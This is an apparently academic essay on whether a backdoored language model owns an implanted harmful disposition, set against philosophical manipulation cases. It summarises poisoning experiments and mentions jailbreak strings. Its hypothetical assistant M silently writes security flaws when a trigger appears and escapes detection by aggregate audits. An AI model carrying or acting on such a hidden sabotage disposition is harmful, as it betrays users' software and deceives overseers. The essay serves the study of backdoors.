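# Manipulation arguments and backdoored AI models: does an implanted harmful disposition belong to the model that carries it?

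## What is a backdoored model, and what would make a disposition its own?

A backdoored language model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does something that an attacker chose in advance. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a format or a whole situation. Attackers often plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means placing text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Security researchers study backdoors because ordinary testing tends to miss them. Backdoors also raise the philosophical question of whether the harmful disposition belongs to the model that carries it or is something foreign to it.

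Philosophers of free will and autonomy have long debated a similar question about people. They imagine someone whose values another person has secretly rewritten, by brainwashing or surgery, and ask whether the acts that follow are the victim's own. Because these cases were designed for humans, applying them to a language model requires an argument at each step, as well as a fairly exact account of what poisoning does to a model and what "own" might mean.

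### From web text to assistant

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these numbers and nobody writes them by hand, which is why Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" and not programmed.

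*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes training in two phases. In the first, pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. To predict how a story about two colleagues competing for the same job continues, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can write the words of many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems.

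The resulting model will continue almost any document but is not yet much of an assistant. In the second phase, post-training, the developer supplies dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the weights further to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This produces a fairly stable character, or persona, which is a pattern of values and manner that the model shows across ordinary conversations. Developers can also train the character directly. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, describes "character training" as work that puts traits, values and manner into the weights, so that the same base persona underlies every conversation.

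A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. For example, a model's weights can give it a disposition to answer in Spanish when a user asks for Spanish, and it has that disposition even when nobody is asking.

Poisoning exploits the first phase, pretraining, because much of the text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Suppose an attacker gets documents into the training data that pair a trigger with some behaviour. Training adjusts the weights to better predict these documents, as it does with all the others. Since the trigger appears almost nowhere else, the new tendency need not affect how the model handles other text.

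Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who study how to detect backdoors, point out that every model already has a nearly endless supply of backdoor-like responses. For example, a model will respond in Spanish if a message begins with an instruction to do so, and nobody minds because the response is harmless. The researchers add that a backdoor worth defending against has to leave the model's abilities and ordinary conduct intact, since otherwise the model would fail its checks and never reach users. Much of what an assistant does well is also triggered by cues in the input, so if something makes a backdoor foreign to a model, it cannot be merely that a cue triggers it.

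### How little poison may suffice

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining up to then. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

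The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave each about twenty tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio. The largest models therefore trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran each set-up three times from different random starts, for 72 models in all.

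The planted behaviour was deliberately harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Gibberish suits an experiment because researchers can measure it during pretraining. They took 300 test passages, had the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

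The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with rises of more than 200 by the end of training. The models still wrote coherently without the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

In smaller experiments on other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the later fine-tuning of an existing assistant so that it complied with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues also found that models nearly always behaved normally when given strings that resembled the trigger without matching it, so the condition that sets off a backdoor can be very narrow.

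The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. In its plain-language account of the study, Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as backdoored code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that behaviour planted in pretraining can persist through ordinary, clean post-training.

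A backdoor that triggers gibberish is also a poor test case for ownership, because random tokens express nothing and nobody would read a value into them. The question of whether a disposition belongs to the model arises only when the triggered behaviour looks like something an agent might do for a reason.

### Coding assistant M

M is a hypothetical coding assistant. An outsider poisoned some of the web text used to pretrain it. M's developer didn't notice, and then post-trained M on clean data to be a careful coding assistant. M writes sound code and warns users about insecure habits. If a user asks whether it would ever plant a flaw in someone's software, M says it never would. But when a certain string appears anywhere in a project, M writes a subtle security flaw into the code and doesn't mention it.

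The rates are invented too. M's code contains a serious flaw in 0.2% of responses to ordinary requests and 95% of responses to triggered ones. The flaws in the ordinary responses are plain bugs that any competent programmer occasionally produces.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 contains the string. The string raises the chance of a flaw from 0.2% to 95%, a factor of 475, but M's overall flaw rate is 0.9999 × 0.2% + 0.0001 × 95%, or about 0.21%. An auditor who looked only at this average would see nothing odd, and about one in 22 pieces of M's flawed code would come from the backdoor.

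M is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and it goes beyond what experimenters have shown. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed output, and they leave open whether an attacker could plant subtle flaws tailored to each project just as durably.

### Three senses of "its own"

In the plainest sense, a disposition is M's own if M has it. M is disposed to plant flaws even when no project with the string is open, just as a wine glass is fragile even when it sits in the cupboard. The 95% figure is enough to show that M has this disposition, regardless of who put it there or why.

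People usually mean more than that when they call a trait someone's own. Gary Watson distinguished two aspects of responsibility, attributability and accountability, which Levy sets out in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An act is attributable to a person if it is "expressive of who she is and where she stands on questions of value". She is accountable for the act if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it. For M, the attributability question is whether the disposition expresses what M is like or stands for, and the accountability question is whether M is a fit target of blame or of demands for an answer. Some critics think a single notion of responsibility underlies both, but the distinction is worth keeping for M because the two questions call for different evidence.

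An agent can have a disposition that isn't its own in either of these stronger senses. Suppose a woman with a fever of forty-one degrees shouts abuse at a nurse. She is disposed to do this at that temperature, and may have been all her life without knowing it. Few people would take the shouting to reveal what she thinks of nurses, and few would blame her once the fever had passed. A disposition can also be attributable to an agent who is not fully accountable for it. A four-year-old who hides his sister's toy out of spite shows something real about what he is like, at least at the time, but it would be unfair to blame him as we would an adult.

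M has its disposition as surely as the feverish woman has hers. It is much harder to tell whether the flawed code reflects M's attitude toward its users' interests. M's ordinary conduct suggests that it does not, but all of that conduct comes from untriggered conversations, where a working backdoor has no visible effect.

It is not obvious what blaming M would involve. A developer who discovered the backdoor would withdraw or retrain M, but a carmaker also recalls cars with bad brakes without blaming the cars. Such measures require only that the disposition be M's in the first sense, so the developer can take M offline without settling whether the disposition is M's own in any deeper way.

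### Values without consciousness

We can talk about what M stands for without claiming that M has an inner life. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest position that everyday practice gives some grounds, which other evidence could defeat, for ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, but that ascribing consciousness to them calls for much more caution.

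Marks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing an AI assistant to something like a character in a story that the language model generates. Readers can talk sensibly about a fictional character's goals and values, and Marks and colleagues talk about an assistant's in the same way. They regard it as plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences, and their talk of an assistant's values doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious.

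So "M values sound code" can simply mean that we can predict what M does across a wide range of requests by ascribing this value to it. Accountability may require more. Someone could hold that it is never appropriate to blame a thing that feels nothing, and still think that its conduct shows what it is like.

Ascribing the value to M predicts its behaviour very well on ordinary requests but fails on nearly every triggered one. This is awkward for the modest reading, because either the value needs an exception for triggered requests or it belongs to something narrower than the whole system M.

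### Which M?

The term "backdoored model" could refer to the weights, the character that users meet, or the single conversation now running. Beckmann and Butlin compare such candidates in discussing individuation, the problem of which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. One reason they give for asking is that people hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not for those of others. They also explain that hardware is a poor candidate because one chip can serve many conversations at once, and one conversation can pass between data centres in different states.

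The backdoor is in the weights, in the sense that anyone who copies the weights copies the backdoor too. Whether it occupies a separable part of the network is a further empirical question. But the weights can produce too wide a range of behavior to be a good candidate for the owner of values. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model as the relevant individual partly because the same model behaves very differently across contexts and resists any coherent description. Given a suitable prompt, the weights behind M would also produce the lines of a saboteur in a spy novel. If everything the weights can produce were M's own, both the backdoor and the saboteur would be M's own, and calling the backdoor M's own would tell us very little about M.

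A character need not include every disposition M has. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable dispositional profile that we can identify again on another occasion and interpret as having broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Whether that profile includes M's backdoor depends on which dispositions we count. If we count only those seen in ordinary conversations, the profile excludes the backdoor by definition, so this doesn't settle whether the backdoor belongs to the character. If we count every disposition M has, the profile includes the backdoor but loses some of the coherence that made it a character. The trigger may also replace one character with another, as some experiments suggest, and the harmful disposition would then belong to the second.

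Marks and colleagues discuss a neighbouring case. Researchers can search for strings of near-nonsense that make an assistant comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings exploit bugs in the underlying language model and distort its portrayal of the assistant, roughly as getting a novelist drunk would make the characters in the novel behave strangely. Extending their comparison to M would attribute the flaw to the underlying model, which corresponds to the novelist, rather than to the assistant character. The comparison fits M only in part, because M's flaws are orderly and serve somebody's purpose, unlike the disorder a drunk novelist produces. Marks and colleagues leave open whether an AI assistant contains sources of agency outside the assistant character.

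Of the candidates, philosophers writing on individuation have tended to favour some version of the running conversation. Chalmers links the thing we talk to with the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar candidate, the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that, apart from the transcript, too little connects one computational step with the next for anything to persist through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that internal states do carry forward. For example, when Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, a representation of the rhyme word is active before the line begins and shapes the words that lead up to it.

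Behavioural evidence also points to differences between conversations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares model-level predictions with instance-level predictions, where an instance is the model plus a particular text in its context. Instances of one model are likely to share many beliefs, but evidence from the same instance generally improved the predictions, sometimes substantially.

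A conversation can therefore have something of its own, such as a plan to rhyme on a certain word, which forms within that conversation. M's backdoor is a poor example. The conversation in which the string appears produces the flawed code, so the act is naturally attributed to that conversation. But the disposition behind the act comes with M's weights, so every conversation M is having shares it, including the thousands in which the string will never appear.

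Asking M what "I" refers to would not settle the matter. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports training models on five different accounts of what "I" refers to, among them the weight file and the running process. If developers can train the answer in, M's answer is evidence of little besides its training. Under the study's weights account, any change to the weights produces a different individual, so a clean M and a poisoned M would be two individuals, and the attacker would not have altered either one.

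Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single solution may be clearly correct, and the case of M gives this some support. It seems natural to say that the weights have the disposition and a particular conversation performs the act. Whether the act expresses anything depends mostly on the character, and the obvious comparison is with a person whose character someone else has altered.

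## What do the manipulation cases show about people?

Philosophers invented most manipulation cases to argue about determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at some time in the remote past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely and be morally responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this.

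*Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna, 2014) quotes an early case that Richard Taylor used in 1963 against a simple compatibilist view, on which people act freely as long as nothing stops them from doing what they will. Taylor imagined that he was wired to an instrument and that a physiologist could make him will anything by pressing a button, including squeezing the trigger of a rifle aimed at a passer-by. Nothing would stop him from doing what he willed, but Taylor thought he would be a puppet. Compatibilists could reply that responsible people also weigh reasons and endorse some of their desires but not others. Later philosophers therefore imagined manipulated people with much richer mental lives.

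### Beth, Sally, Plum and Ernie

In 1995 Alfred Mele described two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works all hours and loves it. Beth has thought carefully about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Cyr's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* retells the story with Beth as a student whose professor wants her to study more. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons for each and stays home, which offends her friends. Many people judge that she isn't responsible for letting them down.

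After being brainwashed, Beth cares about the same things as Ann, for the same reasons. On a structural account, which considers only an agent's make-up at the time, the devotion to work therefore belongs to both women or to neither. Anyone who thinks that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not must explain the difference by how each woman acquired it.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes at length a later, more serious pair of Mele's cases, both of which involve killing. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings about it, so he freely set out to get rid of them and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man. Sweet Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth, with a character that left no room for even a desire to do anyone serious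 harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her. On reflection she finds that the desire fits everything she now values, so she makes a plan and kills him that afternoon.

Many people would blame Chuck and not Sally. In Mele's reverse case, manipulators give Chuck Sally's values, and he spends the next day doing charitable deeds. De Marco and Cyr expect many readers to deny Chuck any credit for those deeds. The judgement about Sally is therefore hard to explain as mere sympathy for a victim.

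Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum kills Ms White in four stories. In all of them he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for responsibility: the desire he acts on is not irresistible, he endorses it, he would respond to strong enough reasons against the killing, and he can regulate his conduct by moral reasons. The stories differ in where his selfishness comes from.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think over his situation. This puts his brain into a state that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White. Without the button he would not have been egoistic enough to do it.
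2. Neuroscientists create Plum and program him from the start to reason egoistically much of the time. Thirty years later this leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community train him rigorously into the same egoism, when he is too young to do anything about it.
4. Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes make him exactly as egoistic.

The single button press is Pereboom's revision of an earlier case. In his 2001 version, the scientists produced each of Plum's mental states from moment to moment, and critics objected that Plum hardly counts as an agent. Moore (2024) explains in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* that Pereboom responded by having the scientists intervene once, before Plum deliberates, and leaving the deliberation to Plum.

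In another of Mele's cases, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will grow into Ernie and that Ernie will bring the event about at thirty. Nobody tampers with him after that. De Marco and Cyr call this original-design manipulation, because Diana finishes her work before Ernie is born. Sally's manipulation is mid-life, because she already has values when the psychologists arrive.

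### The argument against compatibilism

Incompatibilists use these cases in an argument with two premises, which De Marco and Cyr set out roughly as follows:

1. The victim is not responsible for the act.
2. The victim does not differ, in any way that bears on responsibility, from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do, and compatibilism is false.

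The version about Ernie is known as the zygote argument. Pereboom's four stories support the second premise. They move from a button in a laboratory to early programming, then to indoctrination, and finally to a normal childhood. Each step looks small, though comparing the first story directly with the last may seem absurd. Pereboom adds that one explanation covers Plum's innocence in the first three stories: causes beyond his control determined his decision. Causes beyond his control also determine his decision in the fourth.

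Compatibilists have to reject one of the premises. McKenna calls rejecting the second a soft-line reply and rejecting the first a hard-line reply. A soft-liner agrees that Sally isn't responsible and looks for something that sets her apart from ordinary people. On a manipulator-focused view, the difference is that another agent steered her. On a bypassing view, it is that the psychologists went around her own capacities to assess and revise her values.

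An incompatibilist can usually answer the soft line by changing the story. If the compatibilist says the manipulator makes the difference, the incompatibilist can replace the psychologists with a freak electrical storm that has the same effect. If the compatibilist says bypassing makes the difference, the incompatibilist can switch to Ernie, who had no capacities to bypass when Diana made him. Several compatibilists take the soft line on Sally and the hard line on Ernie, but they then accept that Ernie is responsible for acting as Diana designed him to act.

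Hard-liners accept this about Sally and Plum too. Harry Frankfurt, who takes the hardest line, denies that it matters at all how people came by the desires they act on. Others think manipulation makes some difference. De Marco and Cyr report that McKenna once held victims of mid-life manipulation to be just as responsible for their acts as anyone else, but responsible for fewer things, since they can't be responsible for the characters they act from. Montminy and Tinney treat responsibility as a matter of degree. They argue that Plum is still responsible after the button press but deserves less blame, because doing the right thing has become harder for him, in the sense that he would hold back in only a small proportion of similar situations.

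### Reasoning back from the ordinary Plum

The hard line is difficult to accept because most people feel strongly that Plum is innocent in the button-press story. McKenna's best-known defence of it takes Pereboom's stories in reverse order. He begins with the fourth, in which Plum had a normal childhood and can feel remorse, pride or ambivalence about what he has done. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism should be undecided about whether this Plum is responsible. Pereboom himself insists that nothing relevant changes from one story to the next. So she should stay undecided as she works back through the indoctrination and the programming to the button press, and conclude that Plum isn't clearly innocent there either.

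Suppose she begins 50% confident that the ordinary Plum is responsible and 5% confident that the Plum manipulated by a button press is. If the two don't differ in any relevant way, she should be equally confident about both, but this doesn't determine how confident she should be. Pereboom wants her to lower the 50%, while McKenna wants her to raise the 5%.

Pereboom replies that she should be open to new evidence, and that a clear intuition about one case ought to move someone who is undecided about an unclear one. McKenna grants that the button press should move her somewhat toward incompatibilism, but he denies that it should settle the matter, because evidence on the other side also counts. He points to real people whom life has changed drastically without their consent, through a religious conversion, the birth of a child or an accident. One of his examples is a woman who came to value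 life intensely because, as a child, she watched a parent die slowly under early, brutal chemotherapy. Few people think she isn't responsible for living by that value. Pereboom concedes that cases like hers count against his position.

McKenna acknowledges that the reversal does not establish that Plum is responsible in any of the four stories. It casts doubt on the first premise of an argument against compatibilism, which McKenna thinks is enough because the incompatibilist has to make the case. The reversal also depends on the second premise, since anyone who thinks a button press differs from a normal childhood in some relevant way has no reason to carry an attitude from either case to the other.

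Another hard-liner, Sofia Jeppsson, recommends looking at the decision from the agent's side. According to Moore, one of her examples is a hologram doctor in a television series, whom an engineer has programmed. Viewers who get to know him think about his reasons and largely forget about the program. Moore is unpersuaded, and asks us to imagine that the scientist makes Plum hallucinate a sunny beach while Plum sits in an operating chair. Nobody would trust Plum over the scientist about where he is, and Moore sees no more reason to trust him about whether he is free. The comparison only partly supports Moore, because the beach is imaginary, whereas Plum does have an egoistic desire and does act on it. He is wrong about where the desire came from, but hard-liners deny that this matters.

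### What the cases suggest about history

Philosophers also use these stories to argue that responsibility, or the ownership of values, depends partly on an agent's past. Cyr distinguishes this use from the attack on compatibilism. Compatibilists can accept this conclusion about the past, and many do.

On a history-sensitive account, whether a value is an agent's own depends partly on how she came to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates this kind of dependence with sunburns and counterfeit money. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a perfect copy of a dollar bill is still a counterfeit, whereas we can find out what an object weighs without knowing its past. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a history-sensitive view of responsibility: sometimes an agent is responsible for an act partly because of how she came to be in the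 condition that produced it, and would not have been responsible had she got there by another route. The cases of Chuck and Sally are meant to show that this happens. If Mele is right, *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020) observes, a variety of accounts that consider only what agents are like and what they do as a result are in trouble.

A variation on Sally's story shows how this use differs from the argument about determinism. Paru starts out as sweet as Sally, and manipulators change her values in much the same way. She dislikes her twin neighbours. But her world is not deterministic, and until the last moment she might choose to kill one twin, choose to kill the other or fall unconscious. She kills one of them. If Paru is innocent, determinism can't be the reason. Stephen Kearns makes a related point, which De Marco and Cyr put as a dilemma. If manipulation itself excuses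 the victim, then the victim differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and the second premise of the argument against compatibilism is false. If it doesn't, the incompatibilist should be able to make the argument without mentioning manipulation.

Only the claim about history bears directly on backdoors. Causes outside M, the poisoned coding assistant, produced both its habit of writing sound code and its habit of planting flaws when triggered. A claim about which histories matter might show that one habit is M's own and the other foreign. An argument that nobody is responsible for what outside causes make them do couldn't show this, because it would apply to both habits equally.

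Even then, a judgment about responsibility need not be a judgment about ownership. John Martin Fischer suggests that people who excuse manipulated agents are noticing that the agents have lost autonomy, but he thinks responsibility doesn't require autonomy. Someone else could say that killing George does express what Sally now stands for, but that blaming her for it is unfair. In Gary Watson's terms, the killing would be attributable to Sally without her being fully accountable for it. Few people who feel that Sally is innocent have said whether they mean that she lacks autonomy or that blaming her is unfair.

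Watson wrote about a real murderer, Robert Alton Harris, who callously killed two boys. Harris had grown up with almost nothing but abuse, followed by youth detention and prison. Watson did not claim that this history left Harris incapable of responsible action, only that people who learn about it become ambivalent about blaming him. Their ambivalence is evidence that history affects how people feel about blame, but it is much weaker than the clear acquittal that readers are supposed to give Sally.

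### From a twitching arm to a new character

The psychologists manipulate Sally globally, replacing her whole system of values so that by morning she has no objection to the murder. In the button-press case, the neuroscientists manipulate Plum only locally, producing one state at one moment and leaving the rest of him unchanged.

Many of the strongest intuitions concern global cases, and a small change can leave responsibility intact. Mele describes Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief overnight. The next day Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele doubts that most readers would deny that Phil is responsible for the good deed. A natural explanation is that Phil still helps out of his old kindness, and the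 implanted belief changes what he thinks of his work but has little to do with why he does it.

Moore gives an example in which a small change seems to matter a lot. A casting agent tells an actress that she will get a part only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her wish for the part, and she agrees. Moore thinks it unlikely that she freely consented, even though her decision meets the compatibilist conditions. The example is powerful, but it concerns consent, and it may take less to invalidate someone's consent than to excuse her for murder. Even without the pill, the agent's threat would cast doubt on her consent. Still, unlike Phil's new belief, the strengthened wish tips the decision.

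Moore's main argument uses intermediate cases between moving someone's body and changing someone's mind. It starts with a case he calls the Body Manipulator, in which a scientist who wants White dead attaches a device to Plum's arm and presses a button. Plum's muscles contract, his arm rises and his finger pulls the trigger, while he looks on bewildered. Everyone agrees that Plum is not responsible, and hard-liners can explain this by pointing out that he didn't want to kill White and didn't even act. Next the scientist moves the device to the motor neurons in Plum's brain that control the arm, which seems to make no difference to his responsibility.

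She then moves further back, one neuron at a time, and the stimulation begins to produce pieces of a mind:

- Plum suddenly forms an intention to shoot, out of nowhere and for no reason.
- He has a desire to kill White and selfish reasons for it, but the scientist has suppressed his moral reasoning, so that no objection occurs to him.
- Moral objections do occur to him, but his strengthened egoism outweighs them. He still doesn't identify with the desire.
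- The scientist stimulates one more region, and Plum now wants to be the kind of person who wants to kill White.

By the end, Plum meets every condition that the compatibilist sets for moral responsibility. Moore finds it incredible that one more jolt of electricity could turn an innocent man into a murderer, and concludes that Plum is innocent throughout.

We should be cautious about an argument that moves one neuron at a time, because removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. Maria Sekatskaya has also built a series that runs the other way, as Moore acknowledges. It begins with a colleague who tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White. Then a neuroscientist poses as the colleague, then she makes Plum hallucinate the conversation, then she implants a false memory of it, and finally she produces the desire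 directly. Plum seems responsible at the start, and no single step seems to excuse him. Moore tries to settle which series is right by proposing that agents are not responsible if forces beyond their control completely cause them to act. But compatibilists reject that test, so it gives them no reason to favor either series.

Moore's steps are useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion, because they show that a manipulator can cause the same shooting while involving more or less of the victim. We can learn a good deal more about what Plum is like by that time from a desire he has weighed against his moral objections and then embraced, whoever produced it, than from the movement of his arm, which reveals nothing about him.

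### Placing M

McKenna suspects that our intuitions, which developed along with everyday practices, become unreliable in cases as strange as Plum's. M's case is even stranger, so our intuitions about it deserve even less weight.

M changes much less than Sally does. The attacker leaves M's careful habits in place, while Sally has no kindness left on the afternoon she kills George. M is more like Plum at the moment someone else presses the button, which causes one piece of behaviour and leaves the rest of him as he was.

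A post-hypnotic suggestion may be even closer to the backdoor. Suppose a hypnotist tells Rosa, a conscientious pharmacist, to double the dose whenever a customer mentions a lighthouse, and then to forget the instruction. (Real hypnotists may have no such power.) Rosa fills prescriptions correctly for years. Then a customer mentions a lighthouse, and she gives him double the prescribed dose. The hypnotist doesn't have to be in the shop, whereas Plum's neuroscientists have to press their button. The suggestion has been in Rosa all along, as the backdoor is in M's weights. The customer doesn't know what he has set off, just as a programmer could open a project containing M's trigger string without knowing what it does.

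M's place in Moore's series is harder to determine. The string might change what M pursues, as the button makes Plum's reasoning more selfish. Or it might trigger flawed code without affecting anything that resembles M's reasons, which would make M more like Plum with the device on his arm. The backdoors that produced gibberish in the experiments on poisoned pretraining look like the arm case. Writing a subtle security flaw that suits the project at hand looks less like that case, because M has to use its knowledge of code.

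Plum and Rosa had their values before anyone interfered with them, but the poison reached M during pretraining, before post-training had given M its careful character. M resembles Ernie in this, although Diana foresaw Ernie's whole life and M's attacker planned a single response. Anyone who claims that the attacker bypassed M's capacities to assess its values will have to explain which capacities M had at that stage.

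So the verdict on Sally does not simply carry over to M. Mele excuses agents like Sally partly because manipulators have suddenly and radically transformed their whole system of values, which hasn't happened to M. Yet the hard line doesn't straightforwardly imply that the backdoor is M's own either. The manipulated people whom Frankfurt holds responsible have been given a new character, not merely "particular feelings and thoughts". He also says that a person's desires aren't genuinely his unless they are fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind. If M's habit of planting flaws is as cut off from the rest of M as the story supposes, a philosopher who thinks that the murder Sally commits is entirely her own could still deny that the flaws are M's.

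## Does a disposition's history decide whether a poisoned model owns it?

M was poisoned during pretraining, before it had a character to corrupt. To see whether the timing matters, imagine a second coding assistant that was poisoned later. Its developer pretrained it on clean text, post-trained it to be as careful as M, and released it. Some months later, the developer updated it on documents that an attacker had tampered with. We can call the two models early M and late M. Both plant a flaw in 95% of their responses when the string appears and behave well otherwise. Suppose also that, by an enormous coincidence, they have exactly the same weights.

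A structural account has to treat early M and late M alike, but a history-sensitive account may distinguish them, depending on which facts about the past it counts as relevant.

### Going around an agent's judgement

Adults usually have some control over their own values. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) quotes Mele's description of this control, in which adults can adjust the strength of a desire to fit what they judge best, assess their principles critically, and change the ones they find wanting. Bypassing changes a person's values without engaging these capacities. Beth's dean first tried ordinary persuasion, which had to overcome everything else she cared about, and it failed. The brainwashers then changed her values without having to convince her of anything.

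On Mele's 1995 account, it also matters whether the agent could get rid of the new value. A value is practically unsheddable if her psychological make-up prevents her from removing or greatly weakening it, and also from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could. Such a value can still be her own. De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, retells Mele's story of two fathers, neither of whom can shed his devotion. Pat brought his about himself. He felt guilty about being a mediocre father and worked for years to become a good one, and now he can't help making sacrifices for his daughter. Paul was selfish and content to be so until scientists implanted the same devotion in him overnight.

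Mele therefore disqualifies only compulsion that the agent did not arrange. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä quote his condition that an agent authentically possesses a value over a period only if she does not have it as a result of such compulsion. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a lasting disgust for cigarettes meets this condition.

Late M can do at least some of what Mele's capacities involve. If a user shows it a bad coding habit, it can explain what is wrong with the habit and decline to adopt it. It does neither when the developer trains it on a poisoned document. The training procedure measures how badly the weights predicted the text and adjusts them, regardless of what M would have said about the text in a conversation. So if late M has capacities to assess its values, the poisoning bypassed them.

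Early M had no such capacities when it was poisoned, because there was not yet an assistant that could object. A view that requires bypassing therefore gives grounds to deny that late M owns its backdoor, but not to deny that early M does, even though the two models have the same weights.

Mele noticed a similar gap in the human case. He imagined a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place, along with reasons for identifying with them. The agent had no capacities for the devil to bypass, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. He calls them innate, and he extends the idea to agents engineered after they come into existence but before they have any relevant control over their mental lives. Early M fits this description fairly well. If M is the weights, the attacker engineered it early in its existence. If M is the character, the attacker acted before M existed,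 as the devil did. Either way the backdoor is compelled, so the difference in timing no longer supports counting it as M's own.

The extension also implies that M doesn't own its careful habits, because they too come from engineering that M didn't arrange. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this consequence for robots in general.

### What M can shed and what its developer can remove

Mele's definition concerns what an agent can do about its own values. M can't change its weights during a conversation, so in his sense it can shed neither the backdoor nor its careful habits. A woman with a fear of flying may not be able to simply decide to stop being afraid, but she can book therapy. M would have done something similar if it knew about its backdoor and reported it, and the developer then retrained it. But M, as described, doesn't know about the backdoor.

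The developer can change the weights, and researchers have had mixed results in removing backdoors this way. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors they planted survived the standard safety training of the time. Since then, the behaviour Hu and colleagues planted has also outlasted clean training, while one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors slowly weakened.

These results matter a great deal for making models safe, but they are much less informative about ownership. Even if the developer could remove M's backdoor in an afternoon, M still could not have removed it by itself. And if every attempt to remove the backdoor failed, that would show only that it was firmly embedded, which can also be true of something foreign to M.

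### The four conditions and the character M never earned

In later work Mele dropped the notion of unsheddable values and proposed a condition with four parts. Mele restates it in his 2025 paper. An agent is not responsible for an act if all of the following hold:

1. For years, until manipulators got hold of him, his values ruled out his even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
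3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values and made the act attractive to him.
4. As a result, either he can't bring himself to do otherwise, because his new values make the case for the act seem so clear, or he can, but only thanks to other implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost.

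Sally meets all four conditions. Mele offers them only as sufficient for an excuse, so an agent who doesn't meet all of them may still have another excuse.

Early M fails the first three conditions because it had no earlier values for the attacker to transform. Late M comes closer to meeting them, since its values before the update arguably ruled out sabotage and it did not agree to the change. But the third condition requires a radical transformation, and late M behaves as it always did on 9,999 requests out of 10,000. De Marco reads Mele as requiring a radical change at least in the relevant sphere of the agent's life. Late M's conduct has changed almost completely in projects that contain the string, but working on files with a certain string in them is not a sphere of life in the way that being a parent is.

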